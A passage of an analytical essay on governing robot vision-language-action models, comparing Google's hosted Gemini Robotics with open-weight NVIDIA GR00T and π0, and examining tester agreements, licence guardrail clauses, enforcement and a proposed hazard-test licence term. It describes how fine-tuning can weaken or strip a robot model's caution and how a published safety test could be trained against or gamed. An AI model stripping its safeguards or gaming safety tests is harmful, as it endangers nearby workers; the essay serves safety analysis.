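Google uses a stricter arrangement for its most capable VLA. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, and Google has provided it to partners including Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Google says Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used the model to assemble car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe, with a 96% success rate.

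When the model runs on Google's servers, Google can supervise the robot while it runs and withdraw a faulty version. It largely loses that ability with an On-Device checkpoint that runs offline. However, using the hosted model means the factory has to accept some delay and the risk of a broken connection.

At the 2025 launch, the larger model also followed difficult instructions better than On-Device did, and Parada recommended it to developers who needed the best results. If the hosted model is still better, a factory with a good connection has a practical reason to choose it, provided Google grants it access, and that choice gives Google more control. A factory with an unreliable network has to use On-Device, the model Google is least able to supervise.

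### What the tester agreement might contain

Google's public pages on the programme do not include the agreement that trusted testers accept, so outsiders can't tell whether testers may use their robots for commercial production, must report accidents, or must delete the model when they leave the programme. These terms matter most after testers download the model, when Google may have no technical means of control and would have to rely on a contract.

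Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published an agreement of this kind. *Our Trusted Tester Terms* (2023) covers Intrinsic's products, not Gemini Robotics, and took effect more than a year before Google announced the first Gemini Robotics model. It is useful only as an example of what such an agreement can require.

Intrinsic's testers may use its products only in a non-production environment and only as Intrinsic instructs, and may not copy, modify or reverse engineer them. The agreement ends automatically after 12 weeks, and either side can end it immediately with written notice. Intrinsic can also suspend a tester at any time.

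Google could not have copied all of these terms, because a ban on modifying the product would defeat the purpose of a fine-tuning programme. It could ban production use, which would reduce the risk to the public by keeping the robots in test areas, but would also stop the packing cell from filling customer orders. However, Innovation Post reports that Google says its work with testers aims to bring the technology towards real use in factories, which suggests that Google would not want such a ban. A 12-week limit would be awkward for an integrator that had promised its customer years of service.

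Ending such an agreement would not necessarily stop a robot. If Google expelled the packing cell's integrator for ignoring a safety instruction, the robot might keep packing cartons with the downloaded checkpoint. To stop it, Google would have to find out that the robot was still running and then enforce the contract.

Intrinsic's confidentiality clause would have the most direct effect on safety if Google's agreement had a similar one. Testers may not disclose the agreement, the products, the programme, their feedback or even the existence of any of these without Intrinsic's written consent, unless a court or government authority compels them to. Under a similar clause in Google's agreement, an integrator that discovered its arms did not stop for gloved hands could report the fault to Google but could not warn other testers directly. Only Google could compare reports from different factories,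 and other testers using the same model would depend on Google to pass the warning on.

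## What open-weight release lets integrators do without the provider

An integrator that chooses an open-weight model can download the files once and adapt the model on its own computers, without applying to anyone or uploading its recordings. NVIDIA publishes its GR00T models this way. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up in San Francisco, does the same with π0 and π0.5. Several of the safety studies described earlier tested these two models.

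### What the developers publish

NVIDIA released the first GR00T model in March 2025. In *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, the company's GEAR research team wrote that it was publishing the weights to help developers solve important problems for society. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason. It mainly sells processors, and according to Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026), wider use of open models increases demand for them. NVIDIA has since released three improved versions, two of which it described in *GR00T N1.5* (2025) and *GR00T N1.6* (2025), and announced a successor.

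| Model | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | First public weights, about 2.2 billion parameters |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | Generalises better and follows instructions better |
| GR00T N1.6 | December 2025 | New vision-language part, better results after fine-tuning |
| GR00T N1.7 | April 2026 | Training on 20,854 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint |
| GR00T 2 | Announced November 2026 | Predicts video as well as movement |

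NVIDIA published the N1.7 weights on Hugging Face and the code for running and fine-tuning the model on GitHub. In its early access announcement, NVIDIA said that the new licence allows production use, and it listed packaging among the suitable jobs. But it also describes early access as a chance for prototyping and research before the full commercial release. The packing cell's integrator may therefore use N1.7 in a factory, although NVIDIA doesn't yet treat it as a finished product.

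NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. The company has already published 100,000 hours of the human video used in training. Infobae reported that Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, promised to release the weights in December, with a smaller version called Turbo and the method for transferring skills between robots. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, noted on 18 November that NVIDIA had not yet announced a licence. The weights still appeared to be unpublished on 1 December, when NVIDIA presented the model again in Washington. Tom's Hardware's report on that event, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, warned that nobody would know how accurate NVIDIA's claims were until it released the new models.

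Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 in its openpi repository in February 2025, with code to run and fine-tune the model, and added π0.5 that September. It also published versions already adapted to common research robots. The company reported that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to teach π0 a range of new tasks. Fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, while retraining all the weights needs a data-centre processor. The company called the release an experiment because it had built the model for its own robots and couldn't promise that it would work on others.

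NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, another open family, includes robot models with 4 billion and 16 billion parameters. NVIDIA says the smaller one can run on the robot's own computer and send commands 15 times a second.

### The packing cell without a provider

Suppose the packing cell's integrator chooses N1.7. After registering for the vision-language part and downloading the files, it records 100 packing runs, perhaps with Isaac Teleop, NVIDIA's recording tool. It saves them in LeRobot format, a common file layout for robot data, and describes its arms to the software so that the model's outputs match the right joints. The training command takes paths to the recordings and to a folder for the finished checkpoint, both of which can be on a computer in the integrator's workshop.

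The integrator then starts a small server program that loads the checkpoint. In NVIDIA's example, this program runs on the same computer as the software that controls the robot. The control software sends it camera images and joint readings and receives movement commands in return, so no data has to leave the building.

NVIDIA can't intervene at any of these steps. It never sees the recordings. Its script sets default training options, but the integrator can change them or write another script. NVIDIA offers simulators for testing, but the integrator needn't use them or report the results. Once the arms start packing, NVIDIA can't watch them or switch off the checkpoint. In its release note for N1.7, NVIDIA invited people who build with the model to get in touch, but integrators don't have to.

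Many customers want this independence. When NVIDIA launched a reference design for a humanoid research robot in 2026, it advertised that researchers would keep control of their robot data, training data and logs, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026). A factory has reason to want the same control, since its recordings may show its staff, its customers' parts and the layout of its floor. Google's route requires the integrator to upload those recordings.

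### How little data GR00T 2 needs

GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move. Its inputs are recent camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state. When the robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model has to predict what the part will do on contact as well as the path of the arm. Because it predicts images, it can also learn from video of people working, which contains no motor commands. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, NVIDIA trained it on 402,730 hours of such video, 10,184 hours of people using a handheld gripper and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control.

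NVIDIA tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that, with no demonstration, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations lasted less than three minutes in total, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers.

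NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, as Infobae reported, citing TechRepublic, which makes the 95% average less surprising. The result also depends on how many tasks missed that threshold. Assuming NVIDIA kept every task that passed, five demonstrations are usually enough if it tried 60 tasks, but enough only about a quarter of the time if it tried 200. The result shows how fast the model learns the tasks that suit it, but an integrator can't tell from it whether packing brackets is one of them.

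The training data included YAM and Franka arms, two kinds of robotic hand and a humanoid. An integrator building a cell around a different arm would probably need more recordings.

Even if each pick succeeded 95% of the time, the cell would fill only about 60% of cartons that take ten picks without a mistake. NVIDIA got better results by adding a reasoning model that splits the job into steps and checks progress. The combined system assembled a toy plane, tractor and car in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts respectively, compared with 71 to 84 without the reasoning model. But planning was slow, and in a rubbish-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

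GR00T 2 may also let integrators train a robot without steering it. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after demonstrations with a handheld gripper. Another robot learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, succeeding 65% of the time. The robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements so the model can adapt to its body. In the packing cell, the people who now pack by hand could record most of the examples themselves. Some of their habits might be harmless for a person but dangerous for a robot, such as reaching into a carton before a colleague's hand is out of it.

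If fine-tuning takes half an hour, the factory could train a new checkpoint for every order. For a careful integrator, testing each one with a box cutter among the brackets and a dummy hand in the carton could easily take longer than the training, but an integrator with open weights can skip those tests.

### Who finds the faults

One safety argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can look for problems that the developer missed or did not disclose. Solaiman made this point about AI in general, and research on robot models supports it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 themselves, which let them show that it learned dangerous tasks from safe examples. Karne and Balaji needed the models' internal activations, which a service that returns only movements does not provide. Outsiders have also built safeguards for existing models. The collision filter in *Your Model Already Knows* reads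 signals inside the VLA, so only someone who has the weights could have developed it.

Nobody can run these experiments on Gemini Robotics On-Device without Google's permission. Google may have found that its model avoids the failures that Chen and colleagues saw in π0, but outsiders could not verify this. A researcher who found a fault in π0 or GR00T could warn every user at once, but Google's testers may not be free to speak publicly.

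Publishing the weights, however, doesn't oblige anybody to test them. Academic researchers have studied a few models on laboratory tasks, but the fine-tuning studies described earlier did not include GR00T. Even if they had, the packing cell would run a checkpoint that no researcher had seen. Google, by contrast, could choose to test every checkpoint before its testers download it.

Better simulators would make this work easier for outsiders and integrators. NVIDIA built digital copies of real workspaces and compared 14 versions of a robot's control software on 25 tasks, both in simulation and on a real YAM arm. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. An integrator could simulate thousands of dangerous situations overnight, such as a person's hand being in a carton, without putting anyone at risk. But the comparison measured only task success,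 so a simulator that predicts which version will pack well may still fail to predict which will hit somebody.

NVIDIA has also announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests that companies can use to assess AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that it tests for problems such as flattery, insecure code and harmful behaviour. These are more relevant to chatbots than to robot arms.

Other arguments for openness are about speed. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA builds open Isaac GR00T humanoid reference design for robotics research*, Steve Cousins, who runs the Stanford Robotics Center, said that the field advances fastest when researchers can start from open platforms, share code and test their work on physical robots. NVIDIA makes a similar argument for sharing models, data and tools through Hugging Face. Faster research could produce better safeguards, but it also makes robots more capable, and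 neither Cousins nor NVIDIA claims that safety will improve as quickly as capability.

Supporters of open models also argue that companies can run them on their own equipment, which protects a factory's data and keeps its robots working when the network fails. Running a model locally doesn't require open weights, since Google built On-Device to work without a connection. But a factory with ordinary open weights doesn't have to worry that a key will expire or that the provider will end the programme.

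### Who fixes them

Shevlane's main objection to publishing a model is that the developer can't take it back. Suppose someone discovered that N1.7 often fails to recognise hands in dark gloves. NVIDIA could publish a warning and a corrected model, and write to the people who registered for the vision-language part. But it couldn't reach a factory that had received its checkpoint from an integrator, and it couldn't make anyone install the correction. The provider of a hosted model could fix the fault in every factory on the same day.

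A factory might not welcome new weights from the provider, because they could change how its arms behave in ways the provider never tested on its equipment. A cell that had passed its safety tests might then move differently. An integrator with its own copy of the weights can keep the version it tested until it has tested the next one. It also won't lose its model because of a provider's business decision, such as OpenAI's retirement of older models that customers had fine-tuned.

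Users of open weights can also correct faults themselves. An integrator could add training examples of the robot withdrawing from hazards, as Chen and colleagues did. The rapid training that makes careless changes easy would also make this correction quick. When NVIDIA moved from N1.6 to N1.7, it told users that their existing settings and workflows would carry over. The packing cell's integrator would still have to retrain the new model on its saved recordings and repeat its tests, but the training would be the easy part. The bigger problem is that someone has to know about the fault and care enough to act. That seems likely at a large manufacturer with a robotics team, and much less likely at a small packing firm whose integrator has moved on to other customers.

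### Who knows which robots are affected

A provider can't warn the users of an adapted model if it doesn't know the model exists. Hugging Face has a partial record, since a model's page can list the model it was adapted from. The page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, a version for research on surgical robots, lists N1.7 as the base model and describes the 601 hours of surgical recordings used to adapt it. Anyone who found a fault in N1.7 would know to check this model too.

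NVIDIA made that version itself and had good reason to label it well. Its *GR00T-N1-2B* page links to four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the original model. There may be many more, because checkpoints that stay on a factory's computer don't appear in the list. The packing cell's model could be fine-tuned five times without anyone outside the factory and the integrator knowing that it was based on GR00T. Google can track fine-tuned versions much better if it keeps records, because testers train through its platform, but it would lose track of any checkpoint that a tester retrained outside that platform.

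Labels also don't control use, because a downloaded model runs the same way whether or not the user reads its warnings. NVIDIA states that the surgical model is ready for commercial use but not intended for clinical deployment or patient care, and leaves developers to make sure the model suits their purpose and to deal with unforeseen misuse.

### Deliberate misuse

The political argument about open weights is mostly about malicious use. In July 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter urging American lawmakers not to restrict open models. Infobae, citing CNBC, reported that security specialists worry attackers will use such models to break into computer systems.

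This concern applies less strongly to robots. A language model that helps with hacking can be copied to thousands of machines, but someone who wants a robot arm to hurt people needs an arm in the same place as the victims. Current VLAs also seem to have weak safeguards, as the experiments described earlier suggest, so withholding the weights would protect little. It would still make a capable model harder to obtain.

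The balance could shift as providers learn to train VLAs that reliably back away from hazards. Publishing such a model would make it safer for an integrator who did not fine-tune it, but a malicious user could probably remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on a few recordings with a gaming computer. A hurried integrator might do the same by accident, which is the more likely danger for the packing cell.

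## Licence conditions: forbidden uses and protected safeguards

An integrator with ordinary weights on its own computer can retrain the model without the provider's help or knowledge. The provider can still set conditions in the licence, the document that permits people to use and copy the model. Three kinds of condition affect safety. A non-commercial limit restricts the model to purposes such as research. An acceptable-use licence allows general use but forbids listed purposes. A guardrail clause ends a user's rights if they weaken the model's safeguards.

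Between December 2025 and April 2026, NVIDIA replaced the non-commercial limit in GR00T's licence with a guardrail clause. It plans to release future versions with neither condition.

### Non-commercial limits

NVIDIA's model page for *GR00T-N1.5-3B* describes it as ready for non-commercial use, and the page for *GR00T-N1.6-3B* links to a non-commercial licence from March 2022. Under that licence, the packing cell's integrator could experiment with N1.6 in its workshop but couldn't sell the finished cell to a factory.

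The licence kept earlier GR00T models out of production because of restrictions on their pre-training data, not for safety reasons. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, park10, a developer who wanted to fine-tune GR00T for industrial robots, asked whether commercial use was possible. After a check with NVIDIA's internal team, the reply was that the licences on the pre-training data ruled out production use. Developers could not buy permission either, since this was "a data issue, not a license choice". NVIDIA lifted the limit with N1.7, presumably because it had solved the data problem, but did not claim that the new model was safer around people.

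A non-commercial limit is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. It allows a university to run robot arms beside students who reach into the workspace, but forbids a company from running the same arms behind a locked fence. It does limit the number of people exposed, since laboratories have fewer robots than factories, and laboratory staff usually understand the robots.

### Lists of forbidden uses

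The best-known acceptable-use licences for AI are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the case for them, arguing that developers could share their work while forbidding harmful applications. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under RAIL licences in 2022. An attachment to the Stable Diffusion licence bans uses including breaking the law, harming minors and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same bans on the next user.

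These lists sort uses by purpose, and the packing cell's purpose is to put brackets into cartons. The cell becomes dangerous if the arms keep moving while someone's hand is in the way. A ban on harmful purposes doesn't cover that fault, because it lies in how the robot performs a permitted task.

A robot model may also inherit a list of forbidden uses from the language model inside it. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built *OpenVLA*, an open research VLA, on Meta's Llama 2. They published their code under the permissive MIT licence, but warned that the trained models remained subject to Meta's licence. That licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids activities that risk death or injury, including operating heavy machinery.

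Meta's ban on operating heavy machinery therefore applies to OpenVLA, but the policy does not define the term, so it is unclear which robots are covered. A Franka arm weighs about 18 kilograms and lifts three, so it is hard to call it heavy machinery. An arm that moves car doors onto a production line fits the term much better. Meta probably had in mind people using a chatbot to control a crane. A cautious integrator could still reasonably avoid OpenVLA for any industrial job, since the ban makes no exception for carefully tested robot cells.

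Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 contain PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model that uses Gemma. The company's openpi repository has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and includes a copy of Google's Gemma terms. Those terms also cover models based on Gemma, so they apply to a rival's robot model even though Google offers its own only through a waitlist.

Google's prohibited-use policy for Gemma doesn't mention machinery. The rule most relevant to robots forbids attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, or to deliberately make the model break the policy. That rule wouldn't cover an integrator who weakened π0's caution by accident. The terms also require anyone who distributes a derived model to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipient. If the packing cell ran on π0, the integrator would have to put those restrictions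 in its contract with the factory.

Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the terms, but it has no remote means of doing so when the model is an ordinary file on a computer beside the arms.

### The armed Spot

Robot makers have placed similar bans on the use of the machines themselves. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, forbids buyers from using it to harm or intimidate people or animals. In February 2021 the Brooklyn art collective MSCHF bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on its back and invited the public to steer it around a gallery over the internet. MSCHF went ahead with the project even though Boston Dynamics had condemned it and warned that any breach of the company's terms of sale would void the warranty and prevent the robot from being updated, serviced, repaired or replaced.

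The dispute between Boston Dynamics and MSCHF shows an acceptable-use term working under nearly ideal conditions. MSCHF had advertised what it was doing, so Boston Dynamics could recognise the purpose without investigating. The company could not stop the event, but it could withhold repairs afterwards, which a robot eventually needs. A downloaded checkpoint, however, doesn't wear out, and a user who has lost the right to updates can keep using the old version.

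In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers went further and pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible. A pledge like this suits weapons because a gun on a robot is visible and hardly ever put there by accident. It is less suited to protecting safeguards, since the packing cell's integrator might have weakened one without anyone, including the integrator, being able to tell.

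### How NVIDIA's guardrail clause came and went

A guardrail clause is meant to protect the model's safe behaviour directly. NVIDIA has included one in the main licence for its open models, but has changed the wording several times.

In June 2024 the NVIDIA Open Model License did not mention guardrails. Its ethics section encouraged users to meet industry standards, take reasonable measures to reduce harm and tell their customers about the model's limitations. The only firm ban was on illegal use, such as unlawful surveillance and harassment. An integrator that never tested its robot for hazards would have ignored some of this advice without breaking the licence, unless it also broke the law.

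By April 2025 NVIDIA had added a guardrail clause under which users would automatically lose their rights if they were to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a protection in the model. The clause covered technical limitations, safety guardrails and their settings, encryption, security, copy protection and authentication. It had no exceptions, so a user who replaced a weak safeguard with a better one would still lose the licence. NVIDIA also replaced its ethics section with a requirement to follow a separate set of Trustworthy AI terms.

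NVIDIA probably did not write the clause with robot arms in mind, since it had put the same warning on the pages for its first Cosmos models, which generate video, in January 2025. It supplied those models with separate guardrail software that screened the user's request and the finished video, and it is easy to tell whether a user has switched off a separate filter.

In October 2025 NVIDIA added an exception that let users weaken or remove a guardrail if they had "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This made the clause much more sensible for fine-tuned models, because a developer could move a protection from the weights to another part of the system. NVIDIA also introduced the label "Special-Purpose Model" for models that are competent only at narrow tasks, and made users responsible for checking a model's documentation for such limits. The licence has no separate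 penalty for using a special-purpose model for other tasks, but the user bears the risk.

The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 April, contains neither the guardrail clause nor the ethics terms. Its licence is irrevocable, except that users lose it if they sue anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. NVIDIA also gave up the power, held since at least 2024, to change the terms when laws or regulations required it and make existing users comply or stop using the model. The old licence still applies to models that NVIDIA released under it.

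On 28 May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases in four model families, including Isaac GR00T. Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, described the change as a simpler and more consistent standard for open models. OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", but anyone who distributes the model must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, the licence does not restrict the field of use. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* adds that users need not publish their modifications.

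Safety conditions cannot easily be added to the licence if it is to remain open source in the usual sense. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted it in August to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source. He affirmed that it meets the requirement not to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A ban on operating machinery would presumably fail that requirement.

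OpenMDW keeps a version of the lawsuit clause, which ends the rights of anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. In the *For Approval* discussion, one participant defended the clause by arguing that nobody should attack a work as unlawful while continuing to exploit it. All of these NVIDIA licences penalise lawsuits over the model in some form, but only the 2025 texts penalise weakening safeguards.

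### Which licence covers which GR00T model

The licence depends on the model, and even NVIDIA's own versions of N1.7 differ.

| Model | Licence for the weights | Production use |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA License | No |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA License | No |
| GR00T N1.6 | Non-commercial licence of March 2022 | No |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA Open Model License, with the guardrail clause | Yes |
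| GR00T-H-N1.7, for surgical research | NVIDIA Open Model License, with the guardrail clause | Yes, but not for patient care |
| GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1, for putting an apple on a plate | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, without the clause | Yes |
| GR00T 2 | Not announced by 18 November 2026, but NVIDIA plans OpenMDW-1.1 for future GR00T models | Not yet known |

N1.7 came out on 17 April 2026, two weeks after the new agreement, but NVIDIA's model card still listed the older licence. The October 2025 version of the guardrail clause therefore binds the packing cell's integrator. The clause doesn't apply to the apple model, which NVIDIA (2026) trained from N1.7 with 402 demonstrations and released in July. NVIDIA owns the derived models it makes, so it can offer them on other terms. Integrators probably can't use the apple model to avoid the clause, because NVIDIA distributes it in a format meant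 for running it, which is awkward to train further.

At least one user has found the terms confusing. In *License not Apache 2.0*, a post on the Hugging Face page for N1.7, hrayo712 pointed out that NVIDIA's GitHub page described the model as fully licensable for commercial use under Apache 2.0, while the model card named the NVIDIA Open Model License. The question has no reply. NVIDIA's overview of its open models lists both licences for GR00T without explaining which covers what.

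Most likely, Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own licence covers the weights. park10 found the same split in an earlier GR00T release. Apache 2.0 has no guardrail clause, so an integrator who read only the GitHub page could believe that nothing in the licence protected the model's safeguards.

GR00T 2's licence will probably have no such clause. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Jim Fan called the coming release open source, which fits the plan to use OpenMDW. NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on Cosmos and has already released Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW. But Maldonado was right to treat the licence as undecided until NVIDIA names it, since NVIDIA released N1.7 under an older licence when a newer one was available.

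### The clause applied to the packing cell

Suppose the integrator builds the packing cell with N1.7. The general model has some tendency to hold still when a hand is in the carton, and fine-tuning on 100 tidy packing runs weakens that tendency. Whether the integrator still has a licence depends on several words in the October 2025 text.

The clause protects only a guardrail "contained in the Model". NVIDIA defines the model to include its learnt weights, so a tendency stored in the weights could qualify. It might also count as a technical limitation, since that term is vague. But the other protections in the clause, such as encryption and authentication, are deliberately installed mechanisms. NVIDIA also states in its N1.7 card that users are responsible for implementing guardrails before deployment, and the evaluation it describes there measures only task success. NVIDIA would struggle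 to argue that the integrator had damaged a guardrail that NVIDIA never described.

A court would therefore probably not treat an undocumented tendency as a guardrail. The argument that it is one would be stronger if NVIDIA had trained the model to back away from hands, as Chen and colleagues did with hazards, and had published how often it succeeded, because the integrator would then know what it had to preserve. If NVIDIA supplied a configuration file that capped the arms' speed and the integrator deleted the cap, that would look much more like removing a guardrail.

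The clause also leaves unclear whether accidental damage counts. Bypassing, disabling and circumventing a safeguard all sound deliberate, but a person can reduce its efficacy without meaning to, and the clause does not mention intent. Read literally, it would end the integrator's rights when the training run finished, with no warning or time to repair the damage. NVIDIA could reply that it clearly did not mean this, because the same licence invites users to create derived models and almost any fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour somewhat. A court might well agree, but the integrator would be relying on a generous reading.

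The clause also does not cover the failure with the best evidence. The VLAs that Chen and colleagues trained on safe tasks learned dangerous ones as well. If the packing cell learns to pack brackets and can then pack an open blade just as well, the integrator has added a skill to a model that had no safeguard against misusing it, without reducing the efficacy of any safeguard.

An integrator that has weakened a guardrail can still rely on the exception for a substitute. A scanner at the bench probably protects hands better than a tendency learned by the model, but it works differently and would not detect a blade among the brackets. The licence does not specify whether "substantially similar" refers to the method or the result. The integrator might need two substitutes, perhaps the scanner for people and a guard model for dangerous objects, and the guard model might miss whole categories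 of hazard, as the one Chen and colleagues tested did.

No one is responsible for approving the substitute safeguard, so the integrator's decision stands unless NVIDIA objects. If the two disagreed, a state or federal court in Santa Clara County, California, would decide under Delaware law. The licence gives the court no test or threshold for judging an industrial robot cell.

The clause also gives the integrator an incentive not to test. Finding out whether fine-tuning weakened the model would require testing it before and after training, and a worse second result would be evidence that the integrator had lost its licence. An integrator that ran no tests could honestly deny knowing about any damage. The October exception weakens this incentive by letting an integrator that finds a problem add a substitute, but the licence offers no reward for testing.

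### How a provider would enforce a condition

NVIDIA would first have to learn of a breach, but the packing cell's checkpoint may never leave the factory. An employee might report the breach, or somebody might publish the modified model. NVIDIA is most likely to find out after an accident, when the injured person's lawyers ask what the robot was running.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had described, in academic papers, a military chatbot built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's policy forbade military uses, and the company called the use unauthorised, but Reuters noted that it had limited ways of enforcing its rules because the models were public. The breach came to light because the researchers published their work, which an integrator with a weakened robot model has no reason to do.

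A provider that knows about a breach can bring a claim in contract or in copyright. A contract claim requires the user to have agreed to the terms. NVIDIA's licence treats anyone who uses the model as having agreed, which a user who never saw the licence could dispute. NVIDIA is in a better position for Cosmos Reason2, the vision-language part of N1.7, because users must register and accept its terms. But the integrator accepted them, not the factory. NVIDIA allows people to attach different terms to the derived models they distribute, so the factory's contract may leave out the guardrail clause. If the factory's own staff later retrained the model and weakened the guardrail, NVIDIA might struggle to show that they had agreed to anything.

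Copyright would bind people who never signed a contract, but it is uncertain whether it covers model weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights during training. People choose the data, network design and training objective, however, which leaves some room for argument. Henderson and Lemley conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely not copyrightable. They add that recent court decisions may weaken contract claims too, because federal copyright law can override private agreements that try to create rights similar to copyright.

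If copyright does protect weights, the guardrail clause should be easier to enforce through copyright than a list of forbidden uses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over software for model railways, an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played a computer game automatically, another appeals court required a link between the broken condition and a right that copyright protects, such as copying or adapting the work. That link is fairly clear for fine-tuning, which produces an adapted copy, but less clear when somebody runs an unchanged model for a forbidden purpose. NVIDIA seems to have drafted its licence with such cases in mind, since it makes the user's rights explicitly conditional on full compliance.

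NVIDIA's remedies are modest. The licence ends automatically, but the robot keeps working, as it would if Google expelled a tester who already had a copy of the model. NVIDIA could ask a court to order the integrator to stop, and its licence lets either side seek urgent relief in any jurisdiction. Damages would be harder to win because NVIDIA gives the model away and so would lose little money from a breach. A court order could also hurt the factory more than the integrator, because it would stop the factory's packing line.

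The indemnity may be more useful. The 2025 licences and the April 2026 agreement require users to cover NVIDIA's legal costs and losses from claims that other people bring over the users' use of the model. If a worker injured by the packing cell sued NVIDIA, NVIDIA could try to recover its costs from the integrator without proving that anyone had weakened a guardrail. That gives the integrator a financial reason to be careful, provided it reads the licence and has enough money for the threat to matter. OpenMDW-1.1 contains no indemnity, although it disclaims liability on behalf of whoever publishes the model.

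AI developers have little experience of enforcing licence terms. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly broke the terms attached to AI models, yet no developer had tried to enforce them with financial penalties or a court order. Some had suspended accounts, which works only for models on the developer's own servers. In March 2023 Meta did use copyright takedown notices against a GitHub project that helped people download leaked weights of its first Llama model. Such a notice can remove a public copy without a judge deciding whether the weights are protected by copyright, but it can't remove a private copy held in a factory.

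A provider may also prefer not to sue. The packing cell's integrator buys NVIDIA's processors, and taking it to court over a fine-tuned model could lose NVIDIA sales, when its rights are uncertain and it would recover little. NVIDIA might be more willing to sue after a serious accident, to show that it had objected to careless use.

### A licence term that asks for a test

The guardrail clause fails on the packing cell mainly because nobody can easily tell whether the integrator has broken it. A provider could instead require evidence about the model that the integrator intends to use:

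> Before a fine-tuned model controls a robot that a person can reach, you must run the provider's published hazard test on that exact checkpoint, using the robot itself or a simulator you have checked against it. You may put the checkpoint into service only if it completes no hazardous task in 150 trials. You must keep the results for as long as the robot is in service. You must also give a copy to the company operating the robot and, on request, to the provider. You must repeat the test after any further fine-tuning.

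The trials for the packing cell might include a dummy hand in the carton, a box cutter among the brackets and an instruction to pack a leaking bottle. A trial would count as a hazardous completion if the arms finished the job anyway.

The number of trials comes from simple probability. If a model completes a hazardous task in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without doing so is

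$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

A model with a 2% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of completing 150 trials without a failure. The fine-tuned π0 that Chen and colleagues tested had a failure rate of 39.6%. A model that bad would fail within the first ten trials more than 99% of the time, so even a small test would catch the worst cases. At two minutes each, all 150 trials would take five hours.

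By the same formula, however, a model with a hazardous completion rate of 0.4%, which π0 reached after training to withdraw from hazards, would still fail the 150-trial test about 45% of the time. The provider could instead run 240 trials and allow one hazardous completion. A model with a 2% rate would still pass only about 5% of the time, while one with a 0.4% rate would pass about 75% of the time. The extra trials would take another three hours on the real arms, or much less work in a simulator.

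A ban on weakening safeguards requires a comparison with the original model, which may have been unable to do the task. A term that requires the finished checkpoint to pass a test needs no such comparison, so it also covers dangerous new skills. A missing test record is enough to prove a breach. Even if the provider never asks for the results, the factory can ask for them before it accepts the robot cell, and an insurer could too. An integrator whose checkpoint fails the test can record more demonstrations, including examples of the robot withdrawing, and try again without having broken the licence.

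But an integrator could train the model on the published test until it passed, while the arms remained dangerous in situations that the test left out. The provider could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret, but it would then have to run those itself or pay someone to do so. A poor model could also pass by luck after repeated attempts, unless the integrator had to report every attempt. A dishonest integrator could invent the results, and the provider would have the same uncertain legal rights as before.

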